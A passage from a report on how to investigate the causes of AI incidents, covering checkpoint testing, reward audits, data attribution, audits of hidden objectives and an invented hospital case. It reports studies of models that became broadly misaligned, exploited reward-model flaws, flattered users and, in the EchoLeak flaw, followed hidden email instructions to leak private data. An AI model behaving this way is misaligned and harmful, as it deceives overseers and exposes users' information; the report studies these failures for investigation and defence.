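Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every few updates and tested each one for both insecure code and misalignment. They compared each model with a matching one trained on secure code to separate emergent misalignment from the general degradation caused by fine-tuning. In one run, the largest model had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment yet. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had learned an average of 93% of the task.

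In those runs, the same examples taught the model to write insecure code first and to misbehave more widely later. An explanation that mentions the examples but not the amount of training would therefore be incomplete. Stopping training earlier might prevent the wider misbehavior, but in two of the seven runs, stopping early enough meant the model learned only 75% and 87% of the task.

Testing saved checkpoints takes far less compute than retraining, but a model's developers can test only the checkpoints they kept, and outsiders usually can't test any. Schreiber and Goldstein had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they varied the learning rate (the size of each update) instead.

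How accurately checkpoints date a change also depends on the test. In Wang and colleagues' mixed datasets, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. A checkpoint can similarly look safe if the test misses an early change. Looking at the weights doesn't solve this, since Rao and colleagues found that sudden changes in the weights didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. And if several ingredients entered training together, their effects may also appear together, so comparing checkpoints can't show which one was responsible.

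### Scoring matched outputs with the reward

When an investigator suspects the reward signal, the easiest test is to score pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected feature. If the model flatters users, each pair could contain the same facts and advice, with praise for the user in only one answer. Consistently higher scores for the answers with praise would show that the reward signal favours praise.

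This is stricter than OpenAI's goblin audit, which matched answers only by task. But an edited answer may be awkward or unlike anything the model would write, and the reward could penalise the awkwardness. It helps to add praise to plain answers as well as remove it from flattering ones, and to use pairs from many tasks.

Scoring a few thousand answers takes little computing compared with training a model, but investigators usually can't access the reward signal because it is private. If a developer combines several signals, the investigator also needs to know how the signals were weighted.

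This test can establish what the reward favours, but not what the model learned from it. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, cheating earned the same reward with and without permission, so an audit of the reward would have given identical results for training runs that produced very different models. As with the goblins, connecting the reward to the behaviour requires retraining the model with a different reward. Wang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. They rewarded one version for accurate answers and another for inaccurate ones, and rewarding inaccuracy caused broad misalignment in several subject areas.

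### Estimating which examples influenced an output

Data attribution starts from an output and works back to the training examples. It estimates how the output would have changed if a given example had been missing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that exact answers require retraining, which would mean a new model for every example. Researchers therefore use approximations, of which influence functions are among the most studied. The basic formula is:

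I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation. L is the model's error on a text, which is low when the model gives that text a high probability. The gradient, ∇L, measures how the error changes when each weight changes slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training error curves around the final weights, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, corrects for that curvature. A high positive score means that without the example, the model would probably have been less likely to produce the output.

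Suppose a model has a single weight, with a gradient of 2 for the output, a gradient of 3 for the training example, and a curvature of 6. The formula gives a score of 2 × 3 ÷ 6, or 1. If the example's gradient were −3, the score would be −1, meaning that the example had made the output less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates the effect of removing the example. With 6,000 training examples, removing the one with a score of 1 would raise the error by only about 1/6,000.

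Sindlinger and colleagues warn that scores for single examples can miss the effect of a group. Removing one piece of insecure code from Betley's dataset would probably change almost nothing, although training on the whole dataset made the model malicious. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the error can fall no further, which is rarely true of language models. For a large model, H is too big to invert, so researchers also have to approximate its inverse.

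To find out whether the scores identify the right data, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models with and without a particular kind of sentence. They then asked whether attribution would find those sentences for behaviour that only the first model had learned. For their largest model trained on general text, the best results varied widely:

| What the model had learned | Relevant sentences among the ten highest-scoring |
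|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are", as in "there are few cars" | Up to 86% |
| Matching reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts about the world | Up to 35% |

An ordinary keyword search found the reflexive sentences every time. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the high-scoring sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Such a sentence may have influenced the answer, because a model can learn to favour a name it sees often. But it would mislead a reader who expected attribution to find the source of the fact.

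These were small models, each trained with one seed. Results for larger models aren't much more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents only 30% to 55% of the time. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

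The computing required is moderate at small scale. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments, including the training, would take about 730 hours on high-end chips. To reduce the computing, they scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the full training data, so they may have missed influential sentences outside the sample. Scoring the pretraining data of a leading model would take far more computing.

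Attribution is therefore more useful for identifying examples that may have caused a behaviour than for proving that they did. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks its method by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model in full. An incident team could run a smaller version of this test by retraining one copy of the model without the suspected examples and another without an equal number of random examples. If the behaviour weakens only in the first copy, the test supports a link between those examples and the behaviour.

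Without that check, the choice of method can influence the conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports their claim even when other methods don't. For example, a developer that preferred to blame internet text over its own fine-tuning examples could report only the scores that supported that explanation. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the method before they see the results, or by publishing the results of every method they tried.

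## What investigators agree on and what they can see

A conclusion can also depend on who investigates. Card argued this without testing it on real teams, but other researchers have compared what different investigators find, mostly in hospitals.

### Professions, manuals and practical limits

Three patients died during dialysis at one hospital, and a court found only the chief nurse guilty. She received a conditional prison sentence, and the hospital removed her from her job. In *On perspective, expertise and differences in accident analyses*, Svenson, Lekberg and Johansson (1999) asked engineers and psychologists who was responsible, and they mostly named parties other than the nurse.

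Part of this difference comes from the purpose of the inquiry. A court must decide whether a person is guilty, while a safety analyst wants to prevent further deaths. But training also seemed to matter when analysts used the same method, which treats an accident as an interaction between people and technology. Those with an engineering background tended to find more human errors than technical ones, which most people would not expect. Training and motivation affected the number of acceptable remedies analysts produced more than their basic account of how the accident developed. A shared method may therefore help people agree more on what happened than on what to do about it.

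Investigation manuals can narrow the search before it starts. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals and found that each was based on a particular picture of how accidents happen. Investigators found causes that fit that picture, and those causes became the problems to fix. An investigator whose manual covered data, rewards and system prompts, but not release decisions, could have found the reward behind GPT-4o's flattery and missed the decision to launch despite testers' doubts.

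The same three researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which somebody could find a remedy that was practical at the time. This is close to Rasmussen's stopping rule. Most of the obstacles the investigators reported resembled the organisational problems that contribute to accidents, rather than flawed thinking. Telling investigators to reason more carefully would therefore probably not remove them.

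Investigators may not experience these limits as pressure. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. Most thought their investigations were free from pressure to go in a particular direction, but the investigators differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents. A team can settle on what Peerally and colleagues call a "cause of mutual convenience" without feeling pushed, because it can come to regard some questions as outside its job.

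### How closely analysts agree

Health care researchers have measured agreement on root causes with a method called PRISMA. *The effect of family-centered care on unplanned emergency room visits* describes how analysts using PRISMA build a causal tree by continually asking why something occurred. The method closely resembles five whys, except that its trees branch.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is, since two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

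κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two reviewers agree on 78% of cases and would agree on 56% by chance, kappa is 0.22 divided by 0.44, or 0.5.

*The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* gives the results of an earlier PRISMA test on reports from Dutch hospitals. The last row of the table below comes from *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, in which a hospital committee twice reviewed the records of patients who had died.

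| Source | What the reviewers had to agree on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* | The root causes themselves | 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 3 |
| The same | The number of root causes | κ = 0.45 |
| The same | The main category of each root cause | κ = 0.70 |
| The same | The detailed category of each root cause | κ = 0.63 |
| *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* | The suspected cause of a preventable event | 78%, κ = 0.5 |

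The PRISMA analysts agreed more on how to classify causes than on how many there were. The number of causes depends on where an analyst branches and where they stop, the decisions that five whys leaves most open. The PRISMA analysts also worked from written reports of the events. Analysts who each had to choose whom to interview and which records to request could easily differ more.

We can learn very little from the committee's result because only nine cases had a suspected cause in both reviews. The 95% confidence interval for its kappa runs from 0 to 1, so the data are compatible with anything from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

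None of these studies tests five whys, and there appears to be no published measurement of how often separate teams using it reach the same root cause. The PRISMA figures suggest that trained analysts can agree fairly well when they use the same method on the same file. Teams drawing a single chain may not agree as well, because they must also choose the same branch.

### Three investigations of one death

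Investigators may also agree because they have all looked in the same place. In October 2010, a patient at a Swedish university hospital was recovering from heart valve surgery when the intensive care unit began to run short of beds. Doctors moved the patient to another unit, whose staff provided the care while the first unit kept formal medical responsibility. A nurse on the night shift later found the patient lifeless.

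In *One event, three investigations*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) compared the reports of three bodies that had investigated the same event. They had thought that bodies with different public functions might reach different conclusions.

| Investigator | Time taken | Length of report |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's organisation | 4 months | 14 pages |
| The health care regulator | 24 months | 18 pages |
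| The national accident investigation authority | 33 months | 81 pages |

All three attributed the death to departures from normal practice that occurred close to it in time and place. The national authority spent eight times as long as the hospital and consulted specialists in behavioural science, medicine and medical technology, but it also focused on events close to the death. Wrigstad and colleagues recommend also examining how the parts of a health system interact, from the ward up to national authorities. For example, asking why the first unit ran short of beds would lead an investigator to look beyond bedside care.

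The three investigations weren't fully independent. The regulator's job was to judge whether the hospital had met its legal duties, and the hospital carried out its own investigation first. Similarly, when several commentators on an AI failure agree that the model learned the behaviour from its data, their agreement adds little evidence if they all rely on the developer's blog post.

### An audit with a planted cause

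These studies can measure agreement but not accuracy, because nobody knew the correct answer for certain. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting the cause themselves. They trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model came to do whatever the documents described as scoring highly with reward models, including exploiting flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

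Four teams who knew nothing about this training then searched the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. Their techniques included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona feature. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

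Only the fourth team had limited access, so the exercise can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck. Still, the result is what one would expect, since anyone who could search the data could find the invented documents. Most people who investigate a commercial model have the same limited access as the fourth team.

The three successes show that investigators can find a cause in training even if they didn't do the training. But the exercise was easier than a typical incident in one respect, because the trainers had deliberately given the model a fairly coherent objective. A real failure may come from several small influences, and investigators have no known answer to check their conclusion against.

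Anthropic later gave AI agents the same puzzle in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent found the hidden objective in about 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Repeating an investigation can therefore help, but even the better system missed the objective more than half the time, although human teams with good access had found it.

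### What outsiders can see

EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little of an incident may be visible from outside. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the failure using public information. The email was clearly one cause, and the software around the model had failed to filter it or block the reply. But they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These possibilities call for different remedies. To distinguish them, the researchers wanted the text the model received, its written reasoning and the records of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

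Ezell and colleagues divide possible causes into three groups. System factors include training and the system prompt. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and the term doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person. They place these errors closest to the harm and trace them back to system and contextual factors. An investigator who finds that "the model misunderstood the request" would therefore ask why it did, instead of ending the analysis.

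The framework also links each kind of suspected cause to records that could support or weaken it. The table simplifies their list.

| Suspected cause | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Training, or a change to it | Descriptions of the data, feedback and training methods; a log of changes for each version |
| The system prompt or surrounding software | The prompt; the inputs and outputs of each software component |
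| A user's request, web page or email | The complete text that the model received |
| A faulty or unavailable tool | The tool's version, its state and any error messages |
| A mistake in handling the task | The model's written reasoning, answers and actions |

The company that built or runs the system holds most of these records, and some may not last long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies, and that it had agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. A user who noticed a pattern after six weeks might find that the early conversations no longer existed.

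Records can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

Even with complete records, investigators would have to infer many of the causal links that involve training. A change log can show that a new reward arrived in the same version as a new habit, which is a good reason to suspect the reward. Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to give investigators access to the same model version and settings to reconstruct an incident. Investigators could then test the effect of the email or the system prompt, but testing the effect of the reward would require retraining, which the recommendations don't include.

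### What databases and report forms record about causes

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news articles and voluntary reports. One of them, the AI Incident Database, uses a taxonomy by Pittaras and McGregor to classify the technical causes of failures. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential", depending on how firmly the label applies (Sidhu et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

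The two marks, "known" and "potential", are useful because a reader can see when a cause is uncertain. But "potential" covers both inferred and assumed links, and a reader can't tell from "known" whether anyone tested the link.

The database attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias", a problem in how its data represented the world. Ezell and colleagues note that better information might have allowed a more precise answer, such as whether the instructions to human raters had produced biased feedback. The database's annotators couldn't ask to see those instructions. Their label reasonably describes the public evidence, but an analysis that treated it as the root cause would stop just before identifying what someone could have done differently.

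Broad categories can also hide differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues cite Paeth and colleagues' example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A taxonomy that recorded only the type of harm and a general technical cause could put both in the same category. An engineer who relied on that category might fix one fault and expect both kinds of accident to stop.

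Official report forms could collect better evidence because governments can require companies to complete them. Sidhu and colleagues compared three approaches:

- **European Commission:** Its template has the open questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" and leaves definitive root causes to a later report.
- **OECD:** The intergovernmental organisation's framework separates direct causes from contributing factors. It has categories such as human error, misuse and overreliance, and lets reporters describe failures in the data, model or wider system.
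- **CSET:** This research centre at Georgetown University proposes categories for causes too, and requests technical documents about the model and its data.

Leaving the root cause until later is sensible because the EU AI Act allows only 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. A developer could check a system prompt in that time but would often struggle to retrain a model and compare the results. The danger is that "the model learned it from its data" goes into the first report as a likely cause and reaches the final one unchanged.

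The OECD's distinction between direct and contributing causes lets an analysis branch, whereas a single box for "the likely cause" encourages reporters to give only one answer. But more categories don't guarantee better evidence, because a reporter can tick a box marked "data" as easily as write "data" in a blank one.

Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, which handles uncertainty carefully in some places. Reporters must mark dates and numbers of affected people as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did without explaining why. They can then select several suspected causes, including organisational ones. But on the form for initial and follow-up reports, they don't have to mark causes in the same way, though they can select "unknown". Adding a field for any comparison that supports each suspected cause would let a regulator distinguish a tested link from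 a guess.

### Causes inferred by language models

Analysing thousands of incident reports would take people a long time, so some researchers have used language models instead. In a four-week course project in 2024, Mylius proposed this as a way to combine evidence about causes across many incidents, and said that users should keep its shortcomings in mind.

A model that reads only a news report has the same gaps in its evidence as a human reader. It may suggest a cause the reporter overlooked, so it can help add branches to the analysis. But it can't establish that a chatbot's raters had poor instructions if the report doesn't mention those instructions, though it may write a fluent explanation that assumes they were poor. The causes it suggests are therefore hypotheses until someone with access to the missing evidence checks them.

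Software engineers can measure how often such explanations are right by using failures whose origin they already know. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six language models on 48,000 simulated failures in cloud systems. For each failure, the model had to identify the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which it had spread. The researchers graded the reasoning as well as the answer and identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure.

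Grading the path matters because a model can name the right component for the wrong reasons. Riddell and colleagues also criticise earlier evaluations that scored a diagnosis by how similar its wording was to that of the correct one, since a partly wrong explanation can use many of the right words. However, the models they tested received a map of how the system's parts depended on each other. No comparable map connects a training example to a chatbot's behaviour, so success on cloud failures wouldn't show that a model can trace a habit to its training.

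MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports another comparison, though it is less like incident analysis than it sounds. In a pilot study, eight language models and two expert reviewers classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. The classifications included the severity of the harm, the level of risk under the EU AI Act, and a "causal" category for the stage of the AI's life at which the harm arose and whether it was intentional.

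The experts worked separately at first. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. They then settled their differences, and MIT compared the models with the resulting consensus. On the causal category, every model agreed with the consensus more than the experts had agreed with each other.

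This standard was lenient. Each expert helped form the consensus and would probably have agreed with it more often than with the other expert, so a model could meet the standard without being as good as either of them. After MIT rewrote the prompt for the EU risk level, Claude Opus 4.6 met the standard on all five classifications, but the researchers had tuned the prompt on the same ten incidents. They plan to hold back other incidents for a fairer test.

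More importantly, the study tested only how models classify reports. The experts and models all read the same reports and could use no outside information. A correct answer meant that a model had classified the report as the experts did, not that anyone had found out why the AI system failed. Opus 4.6 also gave the same classification on 94% of repeated attempts, which is convenient for a database but doesn't show that the classifications were correct, because a model can repeat a mistake.

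### How often reviews end at the model

Nobody appears to have counted how often reviews of AI incidents end at the model or its training. A practitioner writing on the engineering blog tianpan.co claims, without data, that teams write "the model produced an incorrect output" as both the description of an incident and its root cause, then promise to monitor the system more carefully. Safety researchers' findings about stopping rules make this plausible, but the cases in this report can't confirm it, because OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of failures that had already attracted attention.

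The blog recommends naming the type of failure. One of its example answers is that the training data "did not include updated policy information" contradicting what the model had learned by default. This is more specific than "incorrect output", but a company that rents its model usually can't inspect the training data. Unless the company has asked the developer or tested the model's knowledge of the policy, it has replaced a vague answer with an assumed cause.

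A count would be fairly simple to design. Two readers could go through the same sample of incident reviews, recording the last cause in each and whether the review reported a comparison that could have shown that cause to be wrong. How often they agreed would show whether the categories were clear enough to use.

Finding a fair sample would be harder. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers, and about half of the developers described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Those policies don't show how the investigations end, and companies don't publish most of the resulting reviews. A count of published reviews would probably overrepresent companies willing to explain themselves and incidents too prominent to ignore.

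## A worked example of continuing past "the model learned it"

The following incident and its figures are invented. A hospital uses a language model to summarise the notes that arrive with new patients. One patient's note mentions a penicillin allergy near the end, but the summary omits it. A doctor who has read only the summary prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction and needs intensive care.

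The hospital must first protect its other patients. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, a guide to reviewing software failures, requires teams to limit the harm before they begin the analysis. The hospital switches the summaries off the same day but keeps an exact copy of the software for experiments, because changing the original could destroy evidence. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that providers covered by the Act's incident rules must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect later study of the causes.

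### The first chain

A small team meets and writes a chain of four whys.

| Why? | Answer | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the doctor prescribe penicillin? | The summary lacked the allergy | She remembers relying on the summary | Inferred |
| Why did the summary lack it? | The model left it out | The note on file has the allergy and the summary doesn't | Inferred |
| Why did the model leave it out? | It had learned to be brief | Its summaries are short | Inferred |
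| Why had it learned to be brief? | Raters preferred short summaries during training | None | Assumed |

The chain is believable and suggests asking the developer to retrain the model to write longer summaries. But the same model, with the same tendency to be brief, writes all the hospital's summaries, and most of them mention allergies, so the team still has to explain why this one didn't.

### Why this note and not others?

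The patient's note was unusually long, and the allergy came late in it. To test whether position matters, the team collects 400 long notes that mention a penicillin allergy. It moves the mention near the start in 200 notes chosen at random and near the end in the other 200, so the two groups should differ in little else. The model omits the allergy from 2% of summaries in the first group and 23% in the second.

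An engineer then finds that the software limits input length. It passes the first part of a long note to the model and discards the rest without warning. The team lifts the limit on its copy of the software and runs all 400 notes again. This changes the set-up but not the model, like the replays that could separate instructions from weights in Grok's case.

| Position of the allergy | Omitted with the limit | Omitted without the limit |
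|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Near the end | 46 of 200 (23%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

With the limit in place, the gap between the groups is 23 − 2 = 21 percentage points. Lifting the limit reduces the omission rate in the second group by 23 − 5 = 18 points and doesn't change the rate in the first. The cut-off text therefore accounts for 18 of the 21 points, or about 86% of the gap. A learned preference for brevity could explain at most the remaining 3 points.

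The team also checks the patient's own note. The log shows that the software sent the model text that ended before the note mentioned the allergy. When the team removes the limit, the model mentions the allergy in 19 of 20 summaries of the same note.

The first chain went wrong at its second link because the team had compared the summary with the note on file, not with the text the model received. That text didn't mention the allergy, so the model hadn't left it out. A model retrained to write longer summaries would not have received that information either.

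The log was essential, and the hospital could not have created it after the accident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives this as a reason to keep records in advance, because information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of it. The code covers developers of the most advanced models, but a hospital's software supplier has the same problem.

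Comparing the size of a cause with the size of its effect can also reveal a missing branch. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript of a talk by two AWS engineers, gives an example. One server in a hundred had failed, but 3% of requests were returning errors. The failed server returned errors faster than the healthy ones could answer, so the load balancer kept sending it more requests. A team that had stopped at the failed server would have missed the load balancer's role.

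### What the reward might still explain

The remaining 3-point gap comes from only 10 omissions against 4. If position made no difference once the model had the whole note, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The team would need more notes to know whether the gap is real.

But the model still omitted the allergy from 14 of the 400 summaries, or 3.5%, when it had the full text. That is too many for a fact that could save a life, so the explanation about brevity is worth testing for these omissions. The developer could take summaries that lack the allergy, make two longer versions of each, and score all three with the reward signal. One version would add "Allergic to penicillin". The other would add an equally long but unimportant sentence, such as "Lives with his sister", to separate the effect of length from the effect of mentioning the allergy.

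| Effect on the score | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both additions lower it equally | The reward penalises length and gives no credit for the allergy |
| The unimportant sentence lowers it and the allergy raises it | The reward penalises padding but favours including the allergy |
| Neither addition changes it | The reward gives no reason to include the allergy or leave it out |

The first result would support the explanation about brevity, and the second would count strongly against it. Even after the first result, the developer would need to retrain the model to establish a link between the reward and the omissions, as with OpenAI's goblins. It would also need to check the ratings to see whether raters had preferred short summaries, and whether they still did when an important fact was missing.

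The hospital has neither the reward nor the ratings. It sends the developer the three kinds of summary and asks for the scores, but the developer refuses. The team records that it stopped this branch because it lacked access, and names the test that would continue it.

### Why the doctor relied on the summary

The missing allergy harmed the patient only because the doctor trusted the summary, but her decision doesn't make the software irrelevant. According to DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents gives a similar example of indirect causation, in which an AI system misreads a medical image and leads a physician to a wrong decision.

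On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw recommends asking several people for their own accounts of an incident, so the team interviews the doctor and her colleagues about how they use the summaries. They open the full note when something looks odd. This summary looked complete and listed no allergy, so the doctor assumed the patient had none.

The team suspects that a warning would have changed what she did. It asks 40 doctors to prescribe for imaginary patients using summaries of cut-off notes. Of the 20 who see a notice that the software has left out part of the note, 17 open the full note, compared with 4 of the 20 who see no notice. The lack of a warning is now a tested cause of reliance on incomplete summaries, at least in a simulation. The notice might work less well on a busy night shift.

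The team next asks why the hospital approved software with this fault. The hospital's acceptance test used 50 notes, all short enough to fit within the limit. The team repeats the test with ten long notes that mention an allergy near the end, and three of the summaries omit it. At an omission rate of 23%, ten such notes have a 93% chance of producing at least one omission.

All 50 of the original notes came from the day surgery unit, whose staff had volunteered to help. Across the whole hospital, 15% of notes exceed the limit. The chance of a random sample of 50 containing no long notes is about 3 in 10,000, so the decision to use one unit explains why the sample had none. If notes had been short everywhere, the team would have had to look for another explanation.

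### The chain redrawn

The analysis now has several branches. A label in brackets shows how well the evidence supports the link to the line above it.

```
A doctor gave penicillin to an allergic patient
|
+-- The summary lacked the allergy (inferred)
|   |
|   +-- The software cut off the end of the note (tested)
|   |      STOP: the supplier can lift the limit
|   |
|   +-- In some other cases, the model omits an
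|       allergy that it did receive (tested)
|       |
|       +-- The reward favours short summaries (assumed)
|              STOP: no access to the reward
|
+-- The doctor relied on the summary (inferred)
    |
    +-- Nothing showed that text was missing (tested)
    |      STOP: the supplier can add a notice
    |
    +-- The acceptance test had only short notes (tested)
        |
        +-- They all came from day surgery (tested)
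               STOP: the hospital can sample every ward
```

The diagram still includes training, but as an open question about a less frequent fault. The three branches that end in a tested link lead to changes the hospital or its supplier can make without modifying the model.

### A rule for stopping

In this example, the team stops following a branch when its last link has been tested and someone can act on it. If the team has to stop earlier, it records that the reason was a lack of access, money or time.

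Both parts of the first condition are necessary. If the team had only needed a cause someone could act on, they could have stopped at the raters' preference for short summaries and retrained the model, which would not have restored the cut-off text. A test alone would have let them stop after showing that allergies late in the text go missing more often, which doesn't tell anyone what to repair.

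The person who can act may be outside the team. The hospital can't change the reward, but the developer can, so the branch stays open until the developer tests it. Otherwise the hospital would find causes only in things it controls, as Rasmussen's account of accident analysis would predict.

One objection is that the rule lets the team stop too soon, because the hospital can lift the input limit without asking why the supplier set one and told nobody. If the supplier has made the same choice in other products, similar failures will follow. *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide* (Duphily, 2014), written for American spacecraft programmes, distinguishes between preventing a failure from recurring in the same design and preventing similar failures in other designs. The second may need a separate investigation with its own funding. The stopping rule is enough for the first, but a hospital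 that buys several products from this supplier has good reason to ask another "why?".

### Minor faults and endless branches

All this would be too much work for a minor fault, and the rule doesn't require it. If a summary misspells the name of a ward, nobody should run an experiment with 400 notes. The team can write "cause not tested, too minor to justify the time" and move on. The EU's code similarly makes the level of detail in documentation and reporting proportionate to the risk.

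Some tests also take little work compared with the remedy they might make unnecessary. Running 400 notes twice means generating 800 summaries and changing one setting, while retraining a model to fix the wrong cause could take far more work. A team can sometimes protect people without settling the cause. Duphily accepts that an investigation may end early if the organisation has corrected every credible cause. The hospital could have a separate program search each full note for allergies and display them above the summary. Like Card's bar-code reader, a reliable search would guard against several causes at once.

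The harder problem is that "lack of money" is an easy excuse. Duphily lists cost and schedule limits among the reasons spacecraft investigators miss the true cause of a failure. Typically they examine the existing test data, choose the most likely explanation and don't try to reproduce the failure. Wilbourn (2017), writing for system administrators, would let a team stop asking why when a cause is outside the organisation's control or too expensive to address, but warns against using "acceptable risk" as an excuse. He argues that if an unplanned outage has caused a panic, the risk wasn't acceptable, and the way the organisation decides which risks to accept is one of the root causes.

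Writing down the reason for stopping helps other people challenge a bad decision, though it can't prevent one. The record should include the test that wasn't run, its likely cost and the name of the person who decided against it. Duphily has the investigation's sponsor make that decision, on the team's recommendation. This separates the people who know the evidence from the person who pays, but a sponsor who wants a quick answer can still stop the investigation.

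Branches also never end by themselves, as Rasmussen recognised. The rule ends each branch but doesn't limit how many a team opens, so the team must decide which to follow first. Measurements help the team decide. The hospital had good reason to pursue the cause of 18 points before the cause of 3. Where nobody can measure the effects, Duphily suggests ranking remedies by their likely benefit and difficulty, which depends more on judgement. If managers decide not to follow every branch, he wants them to make clear that the problem may return.

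### How published guidance compares

The guidance on software failures from AWS and Atlassian, which makes incident-management software, is mostly about how far back to trace the causes. AWS tells teams to continue until they are "confident" that they have found the complete chain of events, and then to plan a remedy for every answer in it. This gives some protection if one answer turns out to be wrong. But the hospital's team could have felt confident about its first chain, in which three of the four answers concerned what the model did or learned.

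Atlassian tells teams to keep investigating until they find the broken process or processes behind an incident, and never to name a person as the root cause. This would rule out blaming the doctor. However, the team could still have called the developer's way of collecting ratings a broken process and stopped there, without evidence that it had affected the summary.

NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) has investigators continue until they identify the organisational causes, reach a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct, or run out of data. The first stopping point goes further than the rule proposed here, and would require the hospital to investigate the supplier's decisions about the input limit. The third resembles stopping for lack of access. When investigators can't be certain of a cause but have more evidence for it than against it, NASA has them mark it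 as "probable" and keep it on the tree until someone disproves it. Under that standard, the reward would not yet qualify as a probable cause of the remaining omissions, because the hospital has no evidence for or against it.

Duphily's rule is the closest match. A team has gone deep enough when it can propose a corrective action that someone can implement and that "will reliably prevent re-occurrence". He leaves this to the team's judgement, whereas the proposed rule requires a comparison first. But he also recommends sorting every piece of information into things the team knows, things it needs to know, opinions, and things it only thinks it knows, and having someone check everything outside the first group. If the hospital's team had done this, "the model received the whole note" would have belonged in the last group, and checking the log would have exposed the mistake before anyone blamed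 the training.

Duphily is stricter about unexplained failures than the proposed rule is. In one of his examples, a spacecraft component reset itself during testing and didn't repeat the fault in 960 hours of further operation. The investigators identified a capacitor as the most probable cause but couldn't confirm it. In such cases he recommends that the team replace all the suspect parts or have independent reviewers approve the remaining risk, with more senior reviewers when the mission is at stake. A hospital could do the same by requiring its medical director to approve the decision to stop any branch that might lead to another serious injury.

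The EU's rules for AI incidents focus more on what to report than on when to stop the analysis. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code for general-purpose AI requires a root cause analysis to cover the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. A provider that had to describe the input would have had a good chance of noticing the cut-off note. The code also allows time for tests of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) states that updates follow every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and the final report is due within 60 days after that.

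The European Commission published its draft report form for high-risk AI systems in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). On the form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a provider's early reports describe the investigations it still plans to carry out, but the final part has no field for those it never finished. A provider could promise to examine the reward and never do so. If the form had a field for which branches stopped early and why, the regulator would know to ask the developer for the scores that the hospital couldn't get.
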